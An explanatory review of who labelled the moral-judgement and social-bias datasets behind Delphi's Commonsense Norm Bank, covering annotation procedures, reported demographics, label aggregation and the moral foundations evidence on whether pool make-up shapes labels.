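# Annotator demographics in moral and social-bias datasets, and what group averages can say about moral views

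## How moral and social-bias datasets are labelled

Moral-judgement datasets pair short texts with verdicts on whether the conduct described is right, wrong or a matter of choice. Social-bias datasets pair texts, mostly social media posts, with labels for offensiveness, toxicity, hate or stereotypes about social groups. Researchers use both to train language models to predict what people would find acceptable, and to test how well they do so. Annotators, usually paid crowd workers, supply these judgements, and a dataset's annotators are called its pool. When several annotators answer the same item, researchers normally combine their answers into one, called the gold label.

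Much of the debate about these annotator pools concerns the Commonsense Norm Bank. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues assembled it from five earlier datasets to train Delphi, a moral-judgement model from the Allen Institute for AI (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021).

### Crowd workers and how researchers screen them

Most Norm Bank annotators worked through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where anyone can post small paid tasks and registered workers pick the ones they want. Prolific, a competing platform geared to academic studies, lets researchers recruit participants by self-reported traits such as age, sex and country. An ordinary task on either platform does not reach a random sample of the public, because people choose whether to sign up and which tasks to take.

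Researchers usually screen their annotators. For *Social Chemistry 101*, the largest of the five sources, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) gave workers a paid quiz on the writing guidelines, then read everything they wrote in a staging pool before admitting them to the main group. For *Moral Stories*, Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues (2020) ran a qualification round, kept reviewing a share of each worker's output, and dropped people who ignored corrections. For *Scruples*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) vetted workers with MACE, a statistical method that estimates each worker's reliability from how well their answers agree with other people's. Quizzes and reviews select for people who follow instructions closely. Scoring by agreement may also screen out careful workers with unusual moral views, because their answers can look much like those of careless workers.

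### From a Reddit title to a training label

In Social Chemistry 101, a worker sees a single line, such as "Wanting to uninvite an (ex?)-friend from my wedding for shit-talking our marriage". This one comes from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a quarrel and strangers vote on who was in the wrong. Forbes and colleagues took only the titles of such posts, not the stories or votes. Their other source lines come from a second Reddit forum, a corpus of short stories and the headlines of the Dear Abby advice column.

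The worker writes one to five rules of thumb from that line, as if explaining the basics of good behaviour to a five-year-old. Each rule must pair an action with a judgement of it, make sense to someone who has not seen the title, and add an idea of its own. The published rules for the wedding conflict. One is that whoever pays for a celebration may choose the guests. Another is that it is reasonable to withdraw the invitation once the friendship is over. A third is that it is "tacky" to tell people they can't come after inviting them. Forbes and colleagues want such conflicts in the data because they regard them as the ingredients of moral dilemmas.

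Next a worker, probably not the one who wrote the rule, fills in what Forbes and colleagues call a breakdown. The worker separates the action (telling an invited person not to come) from the judgement (it's tacky). They then answer multiple-choice questions about how legal the action is where they live, how much cultural pressure they or people they know feel about it, and what portion of people would probably agree with the rule, in five bands from under 1% to over 90%.

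The most important answer for training is the social judgement, which workers mark on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". Forbes and colleagues ask workers to transcribe the judgement already in the rule rather than give their own opinion, and to express any disagreement through their estimate of how many people would agree.

The project produced 292,000 rules and 365,000 breakdowns, so at most about a quarter of the rules have answers from a second annotator. The labels for the rest reflect one person's reading of each rule.

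Jiang and colleagues then turned the breakdowns into training examples. The action becomes the text to judge, sometimes with the original title added as context. The social judgement becomes one of three classes (positive, discretionary or negative), and the rule's own wording, "it's tacky", becomes a free-text answer. A worker would presumably file "tacky" under "bad", which Forbes and colleagues gloss as frowned upon or rude, so a model would learn to class telling an invited person not to come as negative. Jiang and colleagues do not list the estimate of how many people would agree among the training fields, so by their account a rule that its annotator thought controversial counts as much as one that its annotator thought universal.

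### The other four sources

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the ETHICS dataset, which has five tasks covering justice, deontology (duties), virtue ethics, utilitarianism and commonsense morality. In the commonsense task, each worker writes two similar scenarios, one in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and one in which the narrator does not. The researchers avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment in this task. In other tasks, workers write reasonable and unreasonable excuses for refusing a request, or rank experiences by how pleasant a typical person from the US would find them.

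For Moral Stories, Emelin and colleagues excluded controversial norms from Social Chemistry, then offered each worker three of the remaining norms and asked for a story based on one. Each story has seven sentences: the norm, a situation, an intention, a moral action and its consequence, and an immoral action and its consequence. The worker writes one action to follow the norm and the other to break it, which determines their labels without a panel vote.

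Scruples, by Lourie and colleagues, uses the same Reddit forum but keeps the full anecdotes, 32,766 in all, and the 626,714 verdicts that forum users gave on them. In a second part, five Mechanical Turk workers look at each pair of unrelated actions and decide which is less ethical. In one pair, all five thought that telling a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library was less ethical than putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs.

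The Social Bias Inference Corpus covers 44,671 posts from Reddit, Twitter and hate sites. In *Social Bias Frames*, Sap, Gabriel and colleagues (2019) had three workers per post judge whether it was offensive, whether its author meant to offend and whether it was lewd. If a post targeted a group, workers also named the group and wrote out the implied stereotype. The researchers asked whether the post could be "offensive to anyone" because this wording catches more of the offensive posts. It also encourages workers to consider other people's reactions as well as their own.

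### How the Norm Bank merges them

Jiang and colleagues rewrote all five sources as queries with answers. In the free-form part, the query describes an action and the answer is a moral judgement of it. In the yes/no part, the query is a moral statement to accept or reject. They made these statements from the rules in Social Chemistry, flipping the judgements semi-automatically, so "It's okay to turn down trips you don't want to attend" also appears with "wrong" in place of "okay", and the correct answer to that version is no. They rewrote posts from the Social Bias Inference Corpus as acts of saying or posting something, which count as bad if the post was offensive or lewd. A small third part contains comparisons from Scruples.

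| Source | Part of the Norm Bank | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry 101 | Free-form | 971,620 | 58.2% |
| Social Chemistry 101 | Yes/no | 477,514 | 28.6% |
| Moral Stories | Free-form | 144,000 | 8.6% |
| Scruples | Comparisons | 28,296 | 1.7% |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | Free-form | 28,242 | 1.7% |
| ETHICS (short commonsense scenarios only) | Free-form | 20,948 | 1.3% |
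| Total | | 1,670,620 | |

The figure of 1.7 million therefore counts phrasings, which far outnumber the human decisions behind them. Moral Stories, for example, has 12,000 stories with two actions each. Each action appears in six forms (as a statement or a question, and either alone, with the situation, or with the situation and intention), which makes 144,000 phrasings.

Social Chemistry supplies about 87% of the Norm Bank's examples directly. Including Moral Stories, which takes its norms from Social Chemistry, raises the share to about 95%. A description of how the Norm Bank got its labels is therefore mostly a description of Social Chemistry's workers and the instructions they followed.

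### One label per item, or all the answers

Several annotators' answers are usually combined by majority vote, which gives each item the label that most of them chose. To evaluate their models, Sap and colleagues count "yes", "probably" and "maybe" as 1 and every other answer as 0, then average the annotators' values and apply a threshold of 0.5, so two annotators outvote one. Pairs of their workers agreed on whether a post was offensive 76% of the time, so this method discards many minority answers.

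Hendrycks and colleagues instead have five more workers relabel each short commonsense scenario, and keep it only if at least four of them agree. Unlike a majority vote, which hides only the dissenting answers, this filter removes the disputed scenarios themselves, so the finished dataset shows more agreement than there is among people. *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese dataset with the same categories, also excludes examples with split evaluations.

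Most of the Norm Bank never faced a vote, because a single worker supplied the breakdown or the story.

The alternative is to publish disaggregated labels, the separate answers of each annotator. Scruples partly does this by publishing a tally of verdicts for each anecdote (the median anecdote has eight). Lourie and colleagues argue for keeping the tally because an ordinary classifier's output of 0.5 can mean either that the prediction is uncertain or that people are confidently predicted to split evenly. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of methods for handling annotator disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) describe a shift from treating disagreement as noise to predicting it. But they note that few disaggregated datasets include information about who the annotators were. They also cite a study in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about a quarter of the time, so some of the spread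 in any set of answers comes from individual annotators' inconsistency.

### Moral foundations

Several of the studies in this area describe moral outlooks with moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jesse Graham developed. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, trace it to Richard Shweder, who found in India that community and divinity carried moral weight alongside the freedom of the individual. Haidt and Graham sort moral concerns into five foundations, each with its opposite:

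- care, against harm
- fairness, against cheating
- loyalty, against betrayal
- authority, against subversion
- purity (or sanctity), against degradation

Researchers usually group the moral foundations into "individualizing" ones (care and fairness) and "binding" ones (loyalty, authority and purity). In North America, liberals tend to place more value on the individualizing foundations and conservatives on the binding ones.

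Researchers use the moral foundations scheme to classify both texts and people. In Social Chemistry, workers tick the foundations that fit a rule, so a rule against a cheerleader booing her own team goes under loyalty. That label doesn't show how much loyalty matters to the worker who chose it. In the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, respondents rate how relevant 15 considerations are to deciding right and wrong, then say how far they agree with 15 statements, and receive a score on each foundation. Each score is an attitude measure, meaning that it records what a person believes rather than which group the person belongs to.

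### Preference data for language models

Chatbot developers rely on a related kind of label, preference data, in which people rate a model's answers or choose between them. Among the datasets discussed here, the utilitarianism task in ETHICS is the most similar. Hendrycks and colleagues train a model to give each scenario $s$ a number $U(s)$. When people ranked $s_1$ above $s_2$, the training penalty is $-\log \sigma(U(s_1) - U(s_2))$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The penalty shrinks as the model scores the preferred scenario further above the other. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers commonly fit a reward model to preference data with a penalty of the same form, then train the chatbot to score well on it. However, preference annotators typically compare two answers to a user's request and pick the better one overall, so accuracy,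 tone, length and morals can all affect a single choice, and nobody has to state a moral verdict. Xu and Jurgens report that ratings and pairwise choices capture related but distinct judgements, particularly in RLHF, which is a reason not to assume that findings from moral datasets apply to chatbots.

### Three views of why the pool matters

One view, which Fraser and colleagues took as their hypothesis when they tested Delphi, is that the make-up of the annotator pool shapes the labels and, through them, the model. Another is that group averages do not describe individual annotators, so inferring a person's answers from their group's average is an ecological fallacy, the error of treating a group statistic as a fact about individuals. A third is that many labels do not record the annotator's own values, because the task was to transcribe the judgement in somebody else's rule or to guess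 what might offend somebody else.

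## Who the annotators were

Most annotators with published demographics were white, under 40 and educated beyond high school, and those whose politics are known leaned liberal. But published information is limited. For ETHICS and Scruples, two of the Norm Bank's five sources, Fraser and colleagues found only that the annotators were crowd workers on Mechanical Turk.

The table also includes two later datasets to help show whether reporting has improved. For *The Moral Integrity Corpus* (Ziems, Yu and colleagues, 2022), workers wrote rules of thumb about chatbot replies, in a format adapted from Social Chemistry. For *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (Trager, Ziabari and colleagues, 2022), students marked which moral foundations a Reddit comment appeals to.

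| Dataset | Race | Education | Politics | Other details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry 101 | 89% white, 7% Black | 44% bachelor's degree, 36% some college or an associate degree | Not reported for individuals | 137 workers; 55% women; 66% aged 21 to 39; 47% middle class, 41% working class |
| Moral Stories | 77% white | 89% at least some college | Not reported | Mechanical Turk workers |
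| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 82% white; 4% each Asian, Black and Hispanic | Not reported | 63% liberal, 20% conservative | 55% women, 42% men; mean age 36; number of workers not reported |
| ETHICS | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Mechanical Turk workers |
| Scruples | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Mechanical Turk workers |
| Moral Integrity Corpus | Not reported | Not reported | 25% conservative-leaning, pool mainly liberal | 186 workers in the US |
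| Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus | Not reported | Undergraduates | Leaned liberal | 27 students, five of whom did most of the labelling; families wealthier than average |

### The 137 people behind most of the Norm Bank

The gaps for ETHICS and Scruples matter little for Delphi, because those two datasets supplied only 3% of the Norm Bank's examples. About 87% came directly from the Social Chemistry workers' rules and breakdowns.

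Forbes and colleagues describe these workers in unusual detail. Of the workers, 53% were single, 63% had no children, and 94% had spent at least ten years in the US. Nearly half lived in suburbs, with the rest split evenly between cities and the countryside. Many of the source lines concern quarrels between partners or within families, so unmarried or childless people presumably wrote a good share of the rules about marriage and parenting.

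Seven per cent of 137 is only about ten people. Just five or six of the 137 were neither white nor Black, and they have to represent all the Asian, Hispanic, Native American and mixed-race people in the country. Even if those few workers answered differently from everyone else, nobody could tell whether the difference came from their background or from the individuals who happened to sign up.

### Who recorded politics

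Fraser and colleagues wrote that information on political leaning was not available for any of the five sources. This is wrong for the Social Bias Inference Corpus, but the mistake is understandable. In their paper, Sap and colleagues mention that workers could choose to give coarse demographic information, but summarise only gender, age and race. The data they released also have a column for political leaning, as well as columns for age, gender, race and whether the worker identifies as a minority. The sample entry in the documentation belongs to a 27-year-old white woman who gave her politics as liberal.

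The figures in the table come from *Everyone's Voice Matters* (Wan, Kim and Kang, 2023), which used the released data to predict when annotators would disagree. It reports that 63% of the pool was liberal and 20% conservative. Sap and colleagues therefore recorded and published the workers' politics, but left it out of their paper's description of them. One worker in Wan and colleagues' examples appears as "mod-liberal", so the exact percentages may depend on where they placed moderate answers and how they treated anyone who skipped the question.

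Social Chemistry seems to have no data on each worker's own politics. Forbes and colleagues knew which state each worker lived in, and scored each state on a five-point scale, from fully Republican to fully Democratic, by its votes in the last four national elections. They then used the score in a regression of labels on demographics. A conservative in California would get the most Democratic score, so treating the score as the worker's own politics would be an ecological fallacy. Ziems and colleagues are therefore right to list Social Chemistry among the datasets that lack this information, along with Moral Stories, ETHICS and Scruples.

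### Compared with the US public

The 2020 census classed about 62% of US residents as white alone, 12% as Black alone and 6% as Asian alone. About 19% were Hispanic, which the census counts separately from race. All three Norm Bank pools with racial data are much whiter than the US population. In the Social Bias Inference Corpus, the Black share of annotators is about a third of the national figure and the Hispanic share about a fifth. Sap and colleagues also admitted workers from Canada, which makes the comparison slightly inexact but could not explain gaps of this size.

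Age differs about as much. Two thirds of the Social Chemistry workers were between 21 and 39, compared with about a third of US adults.

Among the Social Chemistry workers, 44% had a bachelor's degree, compared with roughly 38% of US adults over 25 who have a bachelor's degree or more. The real gap is probably wider, because the individual records that Wan and colleagues reproduce list "bachelor" and "grad" as separate answers, so the 44% apparently leaves out workers with graduate degrees. Among the Moral Stories workers, 89% had at least some college education, compared with a little over 60% of US adults.

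The annotators differ most from the public in their politics. In Gallup's polling for 2019, about 37% of Americans called themselves conservative and 24% liberal. In Wan and colleagues' figures for the Social Bias Inference Corpus, liberals outnumber conservatives by about three to one. Gender is the only trait on which the annotator pools roughly match the public.

### Compared with other Mechanical Turk workers

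These patterns are not specific to moral datasets. Fraser and colleagues cite a 2016 study of Mechanical Turk samples by Levay and others, which found that US workers were younger on average, more educated, poorer and more often white than the US population. The samples also overrepresented Democrats, and liberals in general. Fraser and colleagues judge that the reported figures for Delphi's sources fit this pattern. The figures do fit for race, education and age. Income is harder to check, because Forbes and colleagues recorded it but summarised only social class.

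Ziems and colleagues use such studies to infer the demographics missing from the table for their own workers. Citing Goodman and others (2013) and Difallah and others (2018), they describe Mechanical Turk workers as less religious, more educated and more likely to be unemployed than the general population. They add that the typical US worker was probably a married man in his 20s or 30s with children.

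The Social Chemistry pool shows how wrong that kind of inference can be. Forbes and colleagues recruited from the same marketplace at around the same time, and most of their workers were women, single and childless. The general studies roughly matched the pool on typical age but not on those three traits. Self-selection and screening can make a pool of one or two hundred workers very different from the marketplace as a whole. Population studies can suggest that the ETHICS and Scruples workers, whose demographics were not recorded, were probably young and well educated, but can't establish what those particular workers were like.

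The people who wrote the texts differed from the annotators. Reddit supplied much of the material for the Norm Bank's sources, and its users skew young and male. A tool that detects dialect from vocabulary classed 78% of the posts in the Social Bias Inference Corpus as what Sap and colleagues call White-aligned English, and found signs of African-American English in fewer than 10%. A post in that corpus is therefore quite likely to be a joke written by a young man and rated by a woman in her thirties. A more varied pool of annotators would still be judging the same posts.

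### Whether reporting has improved

The two 2022 datasets improve on the older ones by recording workers' attitudes, which race or age only weakly indicates. Ziems and colleagues asked all 186 workers for their political leaning and gave them a short version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Liberal workers favoured care and fairness, while conservative workers valued all five foundations more evenly, consistent with earlier research.

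But the Moral Integrity Corpus reports less than Social Chemistry about its annotators' other traits. Ziems and colleagues give no measured figures for gender, age, race or education, and rely on the older marketplace studies instead. A researcher could not use either dataset to find out whether politics or age better explained a label, because the Moral Integrity Corpus lacks data on age and Social Chemistry lacks data on politics.

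Trager and colleagues collected the fullest set of traits. They asked their student annotators for their gender, sexual orientation, age, household income, first language, religion and political ideology, and had them complete a revised version of the moral questionnaire. They report only that the annotators leaned liberal in their politics and moral views and came from families wealthier than the average American family. They withhold the rest for privacy, but other researchers can request it.

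The questionnaire is rich, but it covers only five people, so this record mostly describes them as individuals. Trager and colleagues trained 27 undergraduates for two months, then chose the five who performed best to finish the corpus, judging them by their commitment and by how reliably their labels agreed with other people's. At least three annotators labelled each of the 16,123 comments. As with the scoring of workers in Scruples, choosing people partly for agreement may screen out unusual moral views, although Trager and colleagues told the students not to ignore their own beliefs for the sake of agreeing.

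A few teams measured better in these examples, but their work falls short of a general change in practice. Of the five datasets Wan and colleagues used for subjective tasks such as rating offensiveness and politeness, only Social Chemistry and the Social Bias Inference Corpus included any annotator demographics. In their survey, Xu and Jurgens noted that such information was still scarce in 2026.

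### Shares of workers and shares of labels

A statement that 7% of workers were Black does not mean that Black workers supplied 7% of the labels. On crowdsourcing platforms some people complete a handful of tasks and others complete thousands. If a group makes up a share $w$ of the workers, its share of the labels is

$$\ell = w \times \frac{\bar{n}_g}{\bar{n}},$$

where $\bar{n}_g$ is the average number of labels from a member of the group and $\bar{n}$ is the average for the whole pool. The two shares match only if the group's members worked as much as everyone else.

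Ziems and colleagues report shares of both workers and annotations, which is unusual. Conservative-leaning workers made up 25% of their pool and wrote 22% of the annotations, or about 12% fewer per person than the pool average. The whole gap seems to come from one of the two conservative subgroups, which made up 9% of workers but wrote 6% of annotations. The difference is modest, so the worker shares are a fairly good approximation of the annotation shares.

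It is unknown whether the same is true of Social Chemistry, because Forbes and colleagues do not report how the work was divided among its 137 workers. Together they produced 365,000 breakdowns, or about 2,700 each on average. If the ten or so Black workers had completed 500 breakdowns each, they would have supplied about 1.4% of the total, although the table would still list them as 7% of the workers. If they were among the busiest workers, their share of the breakdowns could be well above 7%. The division of work matters more here than for most datasets, because a single person's answer usually stands as the label.

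Three workers judged each post in the Social Bias Inference Corpus. Of all the workers, 82% were white and 4% were Black. If the posts had gone to workers at random, and everyone had done the same amount of work, about 55% of posts would have had three white annotators ($0.82^3$) and about 12% would have had at least one Black annotator. Black annotators would have formed a majority on about one post in 200, or roughly 200 of the 44,671 posts. Under majority voting, a group with 4% of the workers would therefore decide far fewer than 4% of the labels on its own, even if its members all agreed with one another and disagreed with everyone else.

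The public files for this corpus give each worker a scrambled identity code, so anyone can count how many posts each person labelled and check who was on each panel, rather than rely on assumptions. Sap and colleagues capped the number of posts a person could label in a day, to limit exposure to disturbing material. The cap may have kept a few people from labelling most of the posts, though a worker could still return every day.

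### Broad categories and missing files

The racial and ethnic categories are broad. Sap and colleagues list "Hispanic" alongside "White" and "Black", while the census records Hispanic origin and race separately, so a white Hispanic worker would fall into one category in the first scheme and two in the second. "Asian" covers people whose families came from countries with very different religious and moral traditions, and "white" covers nearly all the annotators. Religion might well be more informative than race for moral questions, but among the datasets in the table, only the Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus has a published list of recorded traits that includes religion.

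The class figures for Social Chemistry are even less precise, because workers reported which class they thought they belonged to. Two people with the same job and income could reasonably choose different answers, so the near-even split between middle and working class reflects how the workers saw themselves more than how much money they had.

Even good demographic records are of limited use if other researchers can't link them to the labels. Wan and colleagues needed to match each Social Chemistry worker's traits to that worker's answers, and they thank Maxwell Forbes, the dataset's first author, for sharing the demographic data. This implies that the public release doesn't include it. Researchers without that data have only the summary percentages, so they can't check, for example, whether the workers who thought a rule controversial were older than those who thought it universal.

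Researchers have good reason to withhold such data, because a file that lists someone's age, race, gender and politics beside thousands of their moral opinions could identify them, particularly in a pool of 137. Sap and colleagues published individual traits under a scrambled identity code, Trager and colleagues release them on request, and Forbes shared them privately. Release on request seems the best compromise for small pools, as long as someone continues to answer the requests in later years.

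### The claim that Delphi's data were diverse

In the first version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues described their data as diverse and said they had used judgements from crowd workers "regardless of age, gender, or sociocultural background". *A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021) counted 16 uses of the word "diverse" and objected that no evidence about the workers supported the description.

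Talat and colleagues distinguish three possible meanings of the claim. It could be about the workers' moral views, but nobody had shown that these varied, and demographic variety would be an imperfect stand-in for them. It could be about the workers' backgrounds, but the source papers' reports suggested a pool that was heavily white and North American. Or it could be about the examples themselves. Talat and colleagues grant some variety here, since the five sources were built for different purposes, but they note that all five rely on Reddit to some degree and that the paper does not analyze how varied the examples are.

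They raise the same complaint about a second group of workers, whom Jiang and colleagues hired to judge whether the model's answers were plausible. Three workers judged each answer, and the majority decided. The paper gave no demographics for these workers either, and did not indicate that anyone had asked about their moral attitudes. If they resembled the annotators whose judgments Delphi was trained on, a high score would partly reflect that resemblance.

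Talat and colleagues are largely right, but they go too far in saying that no evidence was given of workers of different ages, genders and backgrounds. The Delphi paper may have offered none, but the papers behind its two best-documented sources do. Both pools were 55% women, and the Social Chemistry workers included people in their twenties, thirties and forties. The claim that the workers were diverse therefore holds for gender and partly for age, but not for race, and there was hardly any data to test it for moral views. The wording may be part of the problem, because recruiting people "regardless of" their background means ignoring it, and on Mechanical Turk that tends to produce a pool much like the ones in the table.

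Jiang and colleagues did acknowledge in the first version of the paper that the judgements mainly reflected English-speaking cultures of the United States in the 21st century. Their later revision has an appendix on the demographics of the Norm Bank's annotators, the kind of information Talat and colleagues had found missing. In a separate section, they reply to possible counterarguments, such as whether producing moral judgements reinforces norms. One heading still refers to "diverse and potentially contradictory inputs".

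The word matters because Jiang and colleagues justify Delphi as the bottom-up half of a method that they trace to the political philosopher John Rawls. In their account, the method starts by collecting moral opinions from "a wide variety of people". If the annotators were a few hundred mostly white, mostly young Americans, the project drew on a narrower group than the method calls for.

Trager and colleagues make a similar claim about their corpus, although five liberal-leaning students did most of the labelling. They say the field needs a corpus labelled by a diverse group of annotators, and they present theirs as meeting that need. They do publish enough information for readers to judge the claim.

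Ziems and colleagues more carefully accept that any collection of moral judgements reflects its annotators' worldviews, but argue that their data are still representative in the sense that they include all the main considerations. For example, their workers' rules about smoking marijuana illegally covered harm, personal freedom and obeying the law. The researchers expect that the weight people give to each consideration may shift over time, but the considerations will stay much the same. This defence is reasonable for a dataset that lists several competing rules for each case, but it works less well for one that gives a single verdict, because the verdict depends on how much weight each consideration gets.

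Talat and colleagues also raise an objection that better recruitment would not resolve. A varied pool of annotators will produce conflicting judgements, as a survey of moral opinion should, but a model like Delphi has to return one answer. They argue that requiring such a model to learn from diverse judgements comes close to requiring it to contradict itself.

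## The view that the make-up of the pool matters

This view rests on two claims about social groups: that they differ, on average, in what they think is right and wrong, and that they label the same text differently. If both are true, a pool that overrepresents one group will produce a dataset that leans toward that group's views. Fraser and colleagues used this reasoning to predict that Delphi's moral principles would resemble those of young, English-speaking North Americans. Most of the evidence for the first claim comes from psychologists, and most of the evidence for the second comes from researchers who build language datasets.

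### Politics and moral belief

The best-known evidence on moral belief concerns politics. *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2009) tested whether liberals base their morality mainly on care and fairness and conservatives draw on all five foundations more evenly.

In their first study, 1,613 visitors to a research website rated how relevant 15 considerations were to their moral decisions, such as whether someone was denied his or her rights. The researchers then predicted the five foundation scores from politics, age, gender, income and education together. A difference of one standard deviation in politics predicted an average difference of 0.25 standard deviations in the foundation scores, ignoring direction, compared with 0.09 for gender, 0.08 for income, 0.06 for education and 0.05 for age. The political pattern was much the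 same among Americans, Britons and everyone else in the sample.

The second study, with 2,212 volunteers in the US, added statements to agree or disagree with, such as that a soldier should obey orders he disagrees with because that is his duty. Politics mattered more here. Conservatives scored lower on care (−0.32) and fairness (−0.43), and higher on loyalty (0.67), authority (0.62) and purity (0.57). But these coefficients are for underlying traits estimated by the statistical model, and the raw scores are much noisier. The loyalty statements had a reliability of only 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a person's actual loyalty score would be about half as strongly related to politics as the estimated trait is.

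In the third study, people said how much money they would need to kick a dog in the head, renounce their citizenship or get a blood transfusion from a child molester. The options ranged from nothing to a million dollars, followed by "never". Conservatives wanted more money to violate loyalty (0.42), authority (0.31) and purity (0.11), even after the researchers controlled for religious attendance. With the same controls, they also wanted very slightly more to violate care and fairness, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. In the fourth study, the researchers counted words related to each foundation in sermons from liberal and conservative churches, and again found the expected difference.

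In these studies, liberals on average rated loyalty, authority and purity as less relevant than conservatives did, though they did not dismiss them. The gaps were widest between people at the two political extremes. The annotator pools whose politics are known lean liberal, so this evidence suggests that their verdicts would give these three foundations less weight than the public would.

### Age, education and social class

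The pools are also younger and more educated than the public. Vaisey and Miles (2014) found that moral foundations vary systematically across society. According to Fraser and colleagues' summary, older respondents endorsed the most foundations and younger ones the fewest, and highly educated people were less likely to relate to loyalty, authority and purity.

The age effect is usually small. *Age, gender, and score distributions of moral foundations* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 239 samples and 492,298 people in which the average correlation between age and foundation scores was 0.06. A Swedish study found about twice that, and a study in New Zealand found 0.21, with larger effects on the binding foundations. The 2026 paper argues that small increases become substantial over a lifetime, but this is doubtful for a correlation of 0.06. If ages in a sample have a standard deviation of 16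 years, someone 48 years older would score less than a fifth of a standard deviation higher. With the New Zealand correlation, the gap would be substantial, at about 0.6 standard deviations.

Social class may matter more for particular kinds of case. In a 1993 study, Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias gave people in Brazil and the US five short stories about acts that hurt nobody, to test whether they would condemn them. In one, a car kills a family's dog, and the family cooks and eats it. Fraser and colleagues report that people from groups whose morality centred on personal freedom and harm seldom thought the acts wrong, unlike people who relied more on community or divinity. Participants of lower social class were more inclined to condemn the acts. A pool of college-educated Americans would therefore tend to treat such an act as a matter of taste, while many other people would call it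 wrong.

The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale (Kahane and others, 2018) measures utilitarian attitudes with nine statements in two parts. One part covers impartial beneficence, the belief that everyone's welfare counts equally. For example, one statement says that a person must give up a leg if that is the only way to save someone else's life. The other part covers instrumental harm, the belief that hurting some people can be justified for the greater good, as in torturing an innocent person to stop a bomb. Fraser and colleagues report that neither part correlated with age or education. Democrats were more likely to endorse impartial beneficence, and Republicans were more likely to endorse instrumental harm. Balancing a pool by age and education would therefore probably not correct a political skew in its answers to these questions.

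Politics predicts more than the other traits do, at least in these studies. In Graham and colleagues' first model, it counted for roughly three to five times as much as any other trait.

### Doubts about the moral foundations evidence

According to the psychology news site PsyPost, Don Davis, Kenneth Rice and others reported in 2016 that the moral foundations findings do not replicate well among Black Americans. They were challenging what Graham and colleagues had called the moral foundations hypothesis, which links a person's politics to the foundations they rely on. This is a serious objection because the first step depends mostly on that link.

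Later work supports this view. Kivikangas, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues (2021), in *Moral foundations and political orientation*, pooled 89 samples with 33,804 people, and also analysed data from 192,870 visitors to YourMorals.org, the website Graham and colleagues used for their third study. They again found the basic difference between liberals and conservatives. But the effects from the website looked inflated compared with those from independent samples, partly because of its visitors' interest in politics. The link between politics and moral foundations also differed between white and Black respondents. *Remapping the foundations of morality*, in its summary of the meta-analysis, reports that the link was close to zero in Black samples.

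A Black annotator who identifies as liberal may therefore still care about authority or purity. Many devout Black Americans may well call themselves liberal for reasons that have little to do with either. This weakens any attempt to infer a pool's moral views from its politics. It does much less to weaken the broader view that the make-up of the pool matters, and arguably supports it, because a pattern that holds among white respondents and disappears among Black ones is a good example of conclusions that depend on who is in the sample.

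Psychologists have since revised the questionnaire. PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024) reports that the new version splits fairness into equality and proportionality and predicts other psychological measures better than the old one. Adding its scores raised the variance explained in those measures by an average of 13.7%. The researchers concluded that the foundations depend on culture rather than being universal. The revision improves the measurement but does not by itself restore the link with politics among Black Americans.

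Other critics think the questionnaire's wording exaggerates political differences. One loyalty item asks whether someone's action showed love for his or her country, and *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values* objects that the item partly measures feelings about the country. If the item mentioned a labour union instead, liberals might score as more loyal than conservatives.

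Blumenau and Lauderdale raise the doubt most relevant to annotation in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Very Similar Sets of Foundations*. They asked survey respondents in the UK and the US to compare moral violations, and argue that people who disagree about abstract principles do not necessarily have different moral intuitions. Annotators mostly judge particular acts. Scruples workers, for example, pick the less ethical of two actions, which is very close to Blumenau and Lauderdale's task and quite unlike rating the importance of authority in general. The questionnaire results may therefore overstate how much a pool's politics would change its labels. Intuitive guesses about this effect are also unreliable, because people exaggerate how far apart liberals and conservatives are, as Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012) found in *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*.

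### The workers behind Social Chemistry

Annotators might set aside their own beliefs when they label. The most direct test of this for the Norm Bank comes from Forbes and colleagues, who had 50 workers annotate each of 400 rules of thumb. They regressed four of the answers on the workers' traits and controlled for the rule or action, so the coefficients reflect differences between people answering about the same item. They rescaled every trait to a standard deviation of 1. A dash in the table marks a coefficient that was not statistically significant.

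| Trait | How many people would agree with the rule | How many would agree with the judgement of the action | Cultural pressure | Social judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (positive: women higher) | 0.070 | 0.104 | – | – |
| Urban setting | 0.065 | 0.085 | – | – |
| Household size | 0.059 | 0.080 | – | – |
| Politics of home state (positive: Democratic higher) | 0.052 | 0.075 | 0.023 | – |
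| Education | 0.022 | 0.037 | – | 0.025 |
| Income | −0.027 | – | – | – |
| Social class | – | – | – | – |
| Age | – | – | – | – |

Women, city dwellers and people in larger households thought that more people would share a given judgement, but the effects are small. The largest coefficient, 0.104, implies a gap of about 0.21 between women and men, because a yes/no trait split almost evenly has a standard deviation of about 0.5. That gap is about a fifth of one step if Forbes and colleagues left the answers on their original five-step scale, as their description suggests.

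It matters more for Delphi which answers the traits predict than how large any one coefficient is. Education is the only trait that predicts social judgement, the answer that became the Norm Bank's label. Most of the demographic effects are in the estimates of how many people would agree, which apparently were not used to train Delphi. This is roughly what one would expect, since workers were only transcribing the verdict in the rule when they gave the social judgement.

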